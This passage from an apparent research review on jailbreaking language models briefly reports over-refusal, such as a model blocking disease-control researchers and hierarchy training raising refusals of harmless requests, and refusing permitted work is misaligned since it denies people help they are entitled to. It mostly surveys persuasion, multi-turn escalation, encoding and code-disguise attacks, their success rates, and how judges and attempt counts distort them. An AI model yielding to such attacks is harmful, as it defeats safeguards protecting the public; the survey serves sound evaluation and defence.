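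Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by over 30%, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. Better ranking of speakers cannot fully explain this, because Wallace and colleagues put the test jailbreaks in the system message, at the top of the hierarchy. The model may have become more cautious in general, which would fit with the fact that it also refused more harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

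OpenAI has since added a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the four-level version exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th speaker's instructions allow, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The club's rule forbids any reply that reveals the ending. The model can answer in Spanish and still follow the rule, but it drops a request for the ending because no reply could satisfy both. This works only if the model gives each instruction the right level of authority, and a forged note from the organiser is meant to make it give the wrong one.

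To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacking model kept searching for messages that would make the trained model fail. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who could adapt their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also got better at resisting fake system messages, which were left out of its training. However, the training made the model slightly worse in other ways. Its win rate against the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

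*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and weights violations near the top more heavily in training.

None of this training deals directly with pre-filled replies. The hierarchy ranks instructions, but a pre-filled reply is an opening the attacker has written for the model to continue, so it contains no instruction to rank.

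It is also uncertain what models learn from hierarchy training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks, and that a model that cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation can resist forgeries only by relying less on all reasoning. The gains on held-out attacks suggest that hierarchy training teaches something broader, but they do not show that models get better at identifying who is speaking. Ye and colleagues propose using their classifier to test whether defences improve this ability.

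## Socially framed attacks: persuasion, emotion and gradual pressure

A book-club member who wants to know how the novel ends can also ask in plain English and give a reason she should be told, perhaps that she is too ill to finish the book.

Models respond to the reasons users give partly because developers want them to. An assistant that ignored what users said about themselves and their purposes would be a poor assistant, so training encourages models to adjust to context, and attackers can exploit this.

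Escalation, as in the member's run of small questions about the last chapter, doesn't require her to give a reason in any single message. The assistant's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, which now includes an assistant discussing the last chapter. The steps are also small. If the assistant answers each of four small questions 90% of the time, the member gets all four answers in about 66% of conversations (0.9⁴), even if the assistant would almost always decline the direct question. She can also reword any question the assistant declines.

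### Forty techniques from social science

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier attacks for treating models as algorithms to break or as followers of odd instructions, and for overlooking ordinary conversation. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing and grouped them into 13 strategies. Most are respectable, such as citing evidence, giving compliments or appealing to shared values, but some are not, such as threats and false promises. Giarrusso and colleagues later based the persuasion family of their taxonomy on this list.

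Zeng and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any technique they named. In their first experiment, they took 42 requests from 14 categories that OpenAI prohibited, made 20 versions of each request with each technique, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and only the highest grade counted as a success.

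GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but not the persuasive ones. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats generally did worse. Logical appeals were highly effective for requests about practising law without a licence but less so for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeals worked better for campaigning than for law. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

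The second experiment imitated a persistent attacker. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers tried the 40 techniques one after another, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. They allowed up to ten passes through the techniques, or 400 attempts per request, and called each full pass a trial.

| Model | Within 3 trials (120 attempts) | Within 10 trials (400 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
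| Llama 2 | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | Not reported |
| Claude 2 | 0% | Not reported |

The results in the last column depend on the number of attempts as well as on how persuasive each message was. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one of 400 attempts would succeed about 91% of the time. The real chance per attempt must have been higher for most requests, since 88% of requests to GPT-4 succeeded within 120 attempts, but we can't tell from the table how often a single persuasive message worked.

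Zeng and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. But with three trials, the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ by one request out of 50. The zero success rates on Claude probably reflect that it was harder to jailbreak in general, since the four other attacks in the study reached at most 4% on the same models.

### Cialdini's principles, with a control

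A persuasive prompt is longer than a plain request and worded differently, so comparing the two can't show that the persuasion made the difference. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, therefore wrote pairs of prompts based on the seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. In the authority prompt, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control version, the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI.

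The study covered 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The requests were either to insult the user or to explain how to make restricted substances. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used persuasion.

A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It dropped the insult request and asked only about six regulated substances. It ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total. A judge model graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with two human raters' grades. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% with persuasion.

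In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the control and the second for the persuasive version.

| Principle | What the appeal rests on | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Regulated substances, three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's standing | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier request already granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
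| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Too little time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | Family or shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Every principle raised compliance in both studies. In the second, compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly so for 19. The smaller overall effect may mean that reasoning helps models resist, and the models sometimes noted in their written reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. But the models and the mix of requests also changed between the studies, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Meincke and colleagues also warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording of each one. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in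 Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), which also built jailbreaks from principles of persuasion, found that models differ in which principles are effective on them.

The second study is most informative about borderline requests, because Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion can change the response most easily in such cases, and its effect could be much smaller on requests that models refuse almost every time.

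Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. Oddly, they complied less often with the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Most of the published examples for those four principles also cast the model as a student, which makes them partly role-play, and something in the added text seems to have made the models more cautious. The matched controls are the right comparison for testing whether a social cue matters, but an attacker choosing between these four appeals and no appeal would apparently have done better with the bare question.

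### Pressure over many turns

Commitment had the largest effect in the second study, and it needs at least one earlier exchange. Most early tests of defences gave the attacker only a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against experienced human red-teamers using an ordinary chat window, and compared the results with those of six automated attacks.

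The human attackers succeeded much more often. They even recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove such knowledge. After removing sensitive material, the researchers published the successful jailbreaks as a collection of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. The study is good evidence that defences tuned to single messages can fail in a conversation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of turns, because the attackers were also skilled people rather than programs.

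The networking and security company Cisco has since run automated tests on a larger scale. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results from May 2026 for 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. Cisco also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks on the models, over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows the attack success rates for eight of the models.

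| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn one. GPT-5.4 looked about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversation. Amazon's Nova models, however, did better in conversation than on single prompts, which suggests that extra turns don't always make a model more likely to fail. One likely reason is that many of the single prompts already contained manipulations, such as impersonation, so the two columns don't compare a plain request with a pressured one. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models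 found a more uniform pattern, with multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Cisco's summary.

These results are also about conversation in general more than social pressure. Conley and Chang sort the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, including role-play and splitting a request into pieces. On average, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate (20.0%) and role-play the highest (29.9%). Models differed far more than strategies did, with about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models within every strategy.

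Cisco's design could have raised the success rates, because it chose prompts partly for their difficulty for models and tested the models without the filters and system messages that a finished product might add. But the rates count attacks, and a conversation contained almost five of them on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success may be higher. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells protection against such attacks.

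Press coverage in July mixed these figures with another test. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, cites a Wall Street Journal story that Cisco researchers gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their restrictions on biological weapons within five turns. The headline adds an 88% success rate. That number matches the May result for Grok with reasoning off, which covered many kinds of harm, so it should not be read as a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

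### Are models persuaded, or only confused?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman". Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have agreed, and a model trained to continue such writing picks up those patterns. Human raters then reward it for being polite and cooperative. Giarrusso and colleagues explain persuasion in much the same way. The claim doesn't require a model to feel anything, and Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience".

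Mismatched generalization is another possible explanation. Three sentences about a sick friend may make a request look less like the ones the model learned to refuse. If so, the story works for the same reason Base64 does, not because it appeals to emotion.

The matched pairs are the best evidence that the content of an appeal matters. GPT-4o mini insulted the user 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned a famous AI developer and 32% of the time when it mentioned a man who knows nothing about AI. The two prompts are about equally unusual, so the gap is hard to explain only by how far they are from examples the model was trained to refuse.

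But compliance varied just as much among the control prompts. For the insult, it ranged from 2% to 90% across the seven controls, a wider gap than any principle produced. In the later study, it ranged from 19% to 57% across the controls, and the largest effect of a principle was 36 points. Each principle was also tested with only one wording of the prompt pair. Five hundred repetitions measure the effect of that wording precisely but can't show that another appeal to the same principle would do the same.

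Zeng and colleagues' tests of defences give mixed evidence on whether the persuasive prompts worked because of their reasons or their wording. Rephrasing the prompts before the model saw them cut the success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. A good reason should survive rephrasing, so much of the effect may have come from the wording, although rephrasing can also weaken an appeal. However, small random insertions in the text left Llama 2's rate at 92%, so success did not depend on the exact characters.

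Their prompts may also make the request itself milder. In one published example, the persuasive version dwells on how terrible a danger is and then asks only for a high-level description. A model might answer that because it is an easier question, without being persuaded or confused.

A cleaner experiment would separately vary the strength of the reason, as people rate it, and the distance between the prompt and the requests the model learned to refuse. If models respond to reasons, compliance should rise with the strength of the reason when the distance stays the same. If only unfamiliarity matters, compliance should rise with distance whatever the reason is. Bad reasons would test this especially well. Suppose a book-club member writes three heartfelt sentences about wanting to know the ending so that she can ruin it for everyone else. A human host would become less willing to tell her,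 but a model affected only by unfamiliar text would become more willing. Ye and colleagues found something close to this with imitated reasoning, where absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, but that attack also disguised who was speaking.

Measurements inside the model could also help. A host who gives in to a sick friend still knows she is breaking the club's rule. If persuasion works similarly on a model, its internal signal for harm should stay strong while its tendency to refuse weakens. Chua and colleagues found the reverse for an attack that rewords the request, but they tested only one such attack on one small model.

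The evidence so far suggests that models respond to the meaning of a social cue, but incidental wording can affect them as much. None of these studies shows that models weigh reasons as people do.

### When a true reason and a false one read the same

Developers can't solve the problem by training models to ignore the reasons users give, because some of those reasons are true. Suppose the organiser has given one member permission to hear the ending, and another member falsely claims the same thing in the same words. The assistant receives the same text from both, so it can't tell which of them is lying, however well it reads.

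The best it can do is consider how often such claims are true and what a mistake would cost. Let h be the share of people making the claim who are honest, B the benefit of answering an honest person and L the loss from answering a dishonest one. Answering is worthwhile on average if

h × B > (1 − h) × L.

If 95% of the members who claim permission have it, the assistant should answer unless wrongly revealing an ending does more than 19 times as much harm as rightly revealing one does good. For dangerous information, L can be enormous, so even a few liars may justify refusing everyone. The share h can also change, because more people will make a claim falsely once they learn that it works.

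Both kinds of mistake already happen. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes attackers' prompt logs, studied by Cisco's Talos research group, in which claims of ownership, among other things, got past models' guardrails. Constantin reports the opposite mistake, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

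A user's intentions are hard to read even from a whole conversation. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to choose the user's purpose from six options for each of 609 conversations that users of Luda, a Korean social chatbot, had posted online. GPT-4 matched the human labels 38% of the time and often mistook casual chat for a test of the chatbot. The human labellers themselves agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 is an old model and some of the slang was obscure, but a better model would still encounter users whose words fit more than one purpose.

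A service can avoid some of this problem by checking users' claims against another source. The book club's organiser could list in the system message the members who may hear the ending, and the assistant could then disregard what anyone says about having permission. The service would have to identify its users, and a claim about a sick friend would be harder to verify than club membership.

Where no such check is possible, the model can consider what anyone who might plausibly have asked could do with its answer. The user's story then matters less, as in OpenAI's training of GPT-5 on the safety of its output, but honest experts get the same cautious answer as everyone else. To resist gradual escalation, the model must also judge its answers together, because answers that seem harmless individually can add up to a harmful one.

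## How success is measured, and why the same attack gets different scores

Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts worked on 88% of harmful requests to GPT-4, with up to 120 attempts per request. In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) later ran a version of the same attack on six newer hosted models, and it worked 6.2% of the time, with about one logged query per request. The two studies also used different requests, judges and programs for writing the persuasive messages, so both figures can be correct, but neither is a general success rate for persuasion.

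### What a success rate describes

Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies of jailbreaks and defences and concluded that an ASR does not belong to an attack alone. It belongs to a combination of five things, which they write as

⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩,

where M is the model, A the attack, D any defence around the model, S the sample of requests and J the judge. Each of these includes its settings, such as how many tries the attack gets. If a book club tests its assistant with easier questions, or asks a stricter member to decide what counts as a spoiler, its figure will change even though the assistant and the attack have not.

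To make results comparable, one study ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests and three automated judges throughout. Six of the models were hosted services and five were small open models. Four of the attacks need access to a model's internals, so the hosted models were tested against only the other 16. Every attack had to work within a single turn, which ruled out gradual escalation.

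The table gives results for five of the models with no defence in place. All five are now well behind the leading models. The judge here is GPT-4.1 mini, which was given only the answers.

| Model | Plain request | Average of 16 attacks | Most successful of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.8% (GPTFuzzer) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% (CodeChameleon) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% (CodeChameleon) |
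| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 97.0% (GPTFuzzer) |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71.0% (GPTFuzzer) |

GPTFuzzer is a program that keeps revising prompts until one works, and CodeChameleon is an encoding attack that hides the request in a programming task. GPT-5.2's average of 4.7% combines many attacks that hardly ever worked with one that worked on two requests in five, so it understates the risk from an attacker who has found that one.

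The choice of requests also affects these numbers. Hong and colleagues first put 300 requests to 29 models without any attack, then kept the 50 the models answered most often and the 50 they answered least often. This leaves room for rates to rise or fall, which is useful for comparing methods. But the averages don't estimate how often an attack would work on harmful requests in general.

Attacks with the same name can get different scores if they use different helper models. ABJAttack, one of the 20, uses a helper model to turn the request into a character profile for the target to analyse. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 27% of the time when Qwen3-8B was also the helper and 61% when the helper was Vicuna, an old model with little safety training. GPT-5.2 was a worse helper than Vicuna, partly because it refused to help with 14% of the requests.

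The same goes for defences. One filter on answers cut the hosted models' average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered their accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. By default, the filter could block an answer simply because it contained no refusal phrase.

### Judges that disagree about the same answers

Hong and colleagues took the answers that ABJAttack got from Qwen3-8B and scored them twice with a judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. This judge classifies whether an answer is an example of a described harmful behaviour. The two runs differed only in the description, which was the original harmful request in the first and the attack's rewritten prompt in the second.

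| Helper model | HarmBench judge, original request | HarmBench judge, rewritten prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 92.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0% | 83.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna | 18.0% | 89.0% | 61.0% |

The two descriptions gave rates 71 to 87 percentage points apart. Hong and colleagues suggest that a judge that reads the rewritten prompt may rate an answer as harmful because of sinister material in the prompt, while one that reads the original may not recognise an answer to the disguised version. Their main judge sees only the answer, which avoids both problems, but it can't tell whether a nasty-sounding answer is related to what the attacker wanted. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, an answer has to fulfil the original request. No people labelled these answers, so it is unclear which column is closest to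 the truth.

Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion. One defence adds a specially tuned safety instruction to the prompt. With this defence, the rate of harmful answers rose by 3.2 points according to the main judge, but fell by 2.0 points according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. The HarmBench judge found no clear effect.

A judge can also make two equally safe models look different, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show with a little algebra. Let α be the true share of answers that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

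ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. A similar problem has occurred in practice. Two judges in an earlier study often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

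### Models that look safe because they are confused

Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the disguised ones. Most of the attacks apparently produced harmful answers less often than the plain requests did.

To see why, Hong and colleagues followed each request separately. An attack can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, but it can also turn a harmful answer into a harmless one, and the ASR reflects only the difference:

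change in ASR = newly harmful answers − newly harmless answers.

The difference was 20.4 − 4.2 = 16.2 points for the hosted models and 21.2 − 20.3 = 0.9 points for the small open models under the same 16 attacks. The attacks broke through about equally often in both groups (20.4% and 21.2%). The small models look almost unaffected only because the attacks also spoiled a fifth of the requests, which these models would otherwise have answered.

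Often the model could not interpret the disguised prompt. Ministral-8B wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked plainly, but returned nothing when an attack hid the same request in a coding task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had resisted Base64 attacks in 2023 for much the same reason, which was a limit on its ability and not a safety feature.

Failure to parse can't be the whole explanation, though. On the small models, the persuasion attack made 27.8% of answers newly harmless, compared with 21.1% for CodeChameleon, and persuasive English is not hard to read. Perhaps the rewriting made some requests milder, or the extra text made the models more suspicious. One of the four examples that Hong and colleagues describe is an explicit refusal. Researchers therefore need to read the answers before attributing a falling ASR to safety or to confusion.

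### Rankings that rest on one attack

Hong and colleagues also sorted the attacks into families and compared each family's average success rate when defences were in place. On the hosted models, attacks that transform the prompt (mostly encodings) had the highest average, 2.3 percentage points above attacks in which another model searches for a working prompt. But CodeChameleon succeeded 29.8% of the time, while the other four transformations ranged from 2.4% to 17.7%. Without CodeChameleon, the transformations' average was 1.7 points below that of the search attacks.

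On the small models, the search family led by 3.9 points, but without GPTFuzzer it trailed by 2.0. Each family had only about five attacks, so one unusually effective attack could decide the order. A study that included a different encoding attack might have ranked a different family first.

These families are also a poor guide to whether structural attacks work better than social ones, because one family includes the persuasion attack along with nested fiction and attacks that split a request into pieces.

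### Getting past a refusal and getting useful help

Suppose the book club's assistant, playing a talkative librarian, says it would be delighted to spoil the novel but then talks about the cover instead. A judge that looks only for refusals would count the attack as a success, even though the member still doesn't know the ending.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many published jailbreaks produce answers of this kind. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. They responded with a benchmark of 313 harmful requests whose answers a person could check, and a model that scores each reply as

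score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is either 0 or 1, and the grades for how convincing and how specific the reply is run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that complies but has no content. A reply that is fairly convincing (0.75) but not very specific (0.25) scores 0.5.

To test the scoring, five people rated 1,361 replies to prompts built with 17 jailbreaks. A judge that searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new scoring was off by only 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the jailbreaks backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with people's ranking, against 0.85 for the new scoring. HarmBench's judge also had an average error of only 0.01. But agreement with people on one set of attacks apparently doesn't guarantee agreement on another, since the same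 judge later varied so much on ABJAttack.

Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most did poorly. The best were Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts and PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. Yet these two were among the four weakest of the 16 attacks that Hong and colleagues tested on hosted models. Newer models may resist them better. But Hong and colleagues logged about one query per request for each of the two, and attacks that rely on repeated attempts probably lose the most when queries are few.

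Many jailbreaks produce poor answers, and Souly and colleagues suspected that the disguise itself makes a model less capable. They ran two tests in which refusals could not affect the results. They gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions in the same disguises. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

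### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put a number on this loss. It is difficult to mark an answer about weapons, because the marker needs expertise and an uncensored model to compare with. So they made models refuse subjects with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, trained others to refuse them, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded sums to be about bombs and the like. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The tax is

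tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. Before it learned to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR imposed a tax of up to 91% on these, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%.

The eight attacks differed widely in how often they succeeded and how much they reduced accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduced accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. On the reworded sums, PAIR and a related attack got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and the loss of accuracy.

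PAIR may have done so well on StrongREJECT and so badly here partly because StrongREJECT rewards replies for being specific and convincing, and a wrong calculation can be both. PAIR also rewrites the question, which can lose a detail that the calculation depends on, although Nikolić and colleagues tested a version that told the attacking model to change only the surrounding text. A lost detail would matter less in requests for general advice.

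The jailbreak tax, meaning the ability a model loses when jailbroken, was also about the same for larger and smaller models in a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If that held for newer models, it would reassure developers somewhat, because a jailbroken model would be much less useful to a criminal.

### The tax on newer models

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in May 2026. Their set of 28 jailbreaks is unusual because most came from people attacking real products. Fifteen were submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, five came from expert red-teaming organisations, and eight were already public. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used role-play, injected instructions, optimised strings and similar methods. Persuasion is not one of the six mechanisms the catalogue lists, although at least one of the attacks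 also uses an official-sounding pretext.

They applied the jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. To imitate an attacker who makes some effort, they tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then the average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
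|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from the year before.

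The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues may be due as much to the choice of attacks as to the choice of models. All 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested use fixed templates, which disguise the question without changing its content. None has another model rewrite the question, as PAIR does, so the study left out the kind of attack that degraded answers most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. It also covered only Claude models. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on jailbreaks to ruin a capable model's answers.

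Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Across all the models, they lowered accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, and by 12.0% on WMDP, which mainly tests recall. Longer disguises also reduced performance more. In a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks, where a version of Opus 4.6 used tools and delegated work to copies of itself, nine of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. That figure is rough because the model repeatedly stopped using the ciphers it had been told to use.

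Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current safety classifiers, but an automated search found an attack that usually got past them, with almost no loss of accuracy on the test questions.

### What to ask of a reported rate

An attack's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, and 31% for computer-optimised strings. The paper's method got 392 answers to each request and counted as successful if the best of them was harmful, while the computer-optimised strings got only one answer. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success each time would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

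The success rate over repeated attempts also depends on how the chances are spread across requests. Suppose single attempts succeed 2% of the time on average. If every request has a 2% chance, 50 attempts succeed on about 64% of the requests. If one request in ten has a 20% chance and the others have none, 50 attempts succeed on only about 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in two Llama 2 models. Choosing words more randomly mostly left the single-attempt rate at around 20%, but it gave more of the requests some chance of success, so the best-of-49 rate rose.

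A fair comparison therefore requires giving plain requests as many attempts as the jailbreak, but evaluations often give them fewer. A large evaluation by Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts and each plain request one, and the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times, with more random sampling, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original evaluation had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

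A high rate for plain requests can also mean that the requests are not very harmful. The same evaluation counted a question about tips for using adult dating apps as a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Reading a few of the requests is a quick way to check for this problem.

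Readers can interpret a success rate better if they know what the judge saw (the original request, the disguised one or only the answer) and how often it agreed with people on each model and each attack separately. An overall accuracy figure can hide errors that make one attack look better than another. It also helps to know whether the unsuccessful replies were refusals or confused answers, and whether anyone checked that the successful ones were correct.

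Many papers don't give enough detail to answer these questions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation. Such papers can still show that an attack is possible, which may be enough for a developer to start fixing it, but their success rates can't be used to rank the attack against others.

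## Structural and social attacks compared on the same models

Benchmarks that run both kinds of attack on the same models usually include many structural attacks and only one or two social ones. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues is especially useful because it also measures how well each attack transfers to other models, how consistent it is and how many tokens it uses.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

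Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the answers, LlamaGuard was used as a second check, and people settled disagreements. The table shows the six attacks most relevant to the comparison. PAP is Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack.

| Attack | Method | Average ASR | ASR on other models | Inconsistency (β) | Tokens used |
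|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewords the request and sets it inside another task | 66.6% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | Approaches the subject over several turns | 61.4% | 30.6% | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| CodeAttacker | Recasts the request as program code | 54.6% | 18.0% | 0.06 | 889 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 48.6% | 35.8% | 0.20 | 13,790 |
| MultiJail | Translates the request | 29.7% | 19.2% | 0.18 | 1,827 |
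| CipherChat | Enciphers the request | 27.4% | 3.7% | 0.27 | 3,890 |

Persuasion beat CipherChat on eight of the ten models, but it beat CodeAttacker on only four. Persuasion did worst on the two models that Xu and colleagues rank as most robust, succeeding on 10% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini and 15% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same two models, CodeAttacker reached 33% and 40%, and ReNeLLM 68.5% and 79.5%.

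CodeAttacker also used by far the fewest tokens. It inserts each request into a fixed template, while PAP needs another model to write a persuasive message. PAP used more than 15 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker, and ActorBreaker used 92 times as many. These counts come from attacks on one small model, Llama 3 8B, and would differ on others.

To measure transfer, the researchers wrote attack prompts against one model and sent them to another. They divide the success rate on the new model (η) by the rate on the original one (α):

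γ = η / α.

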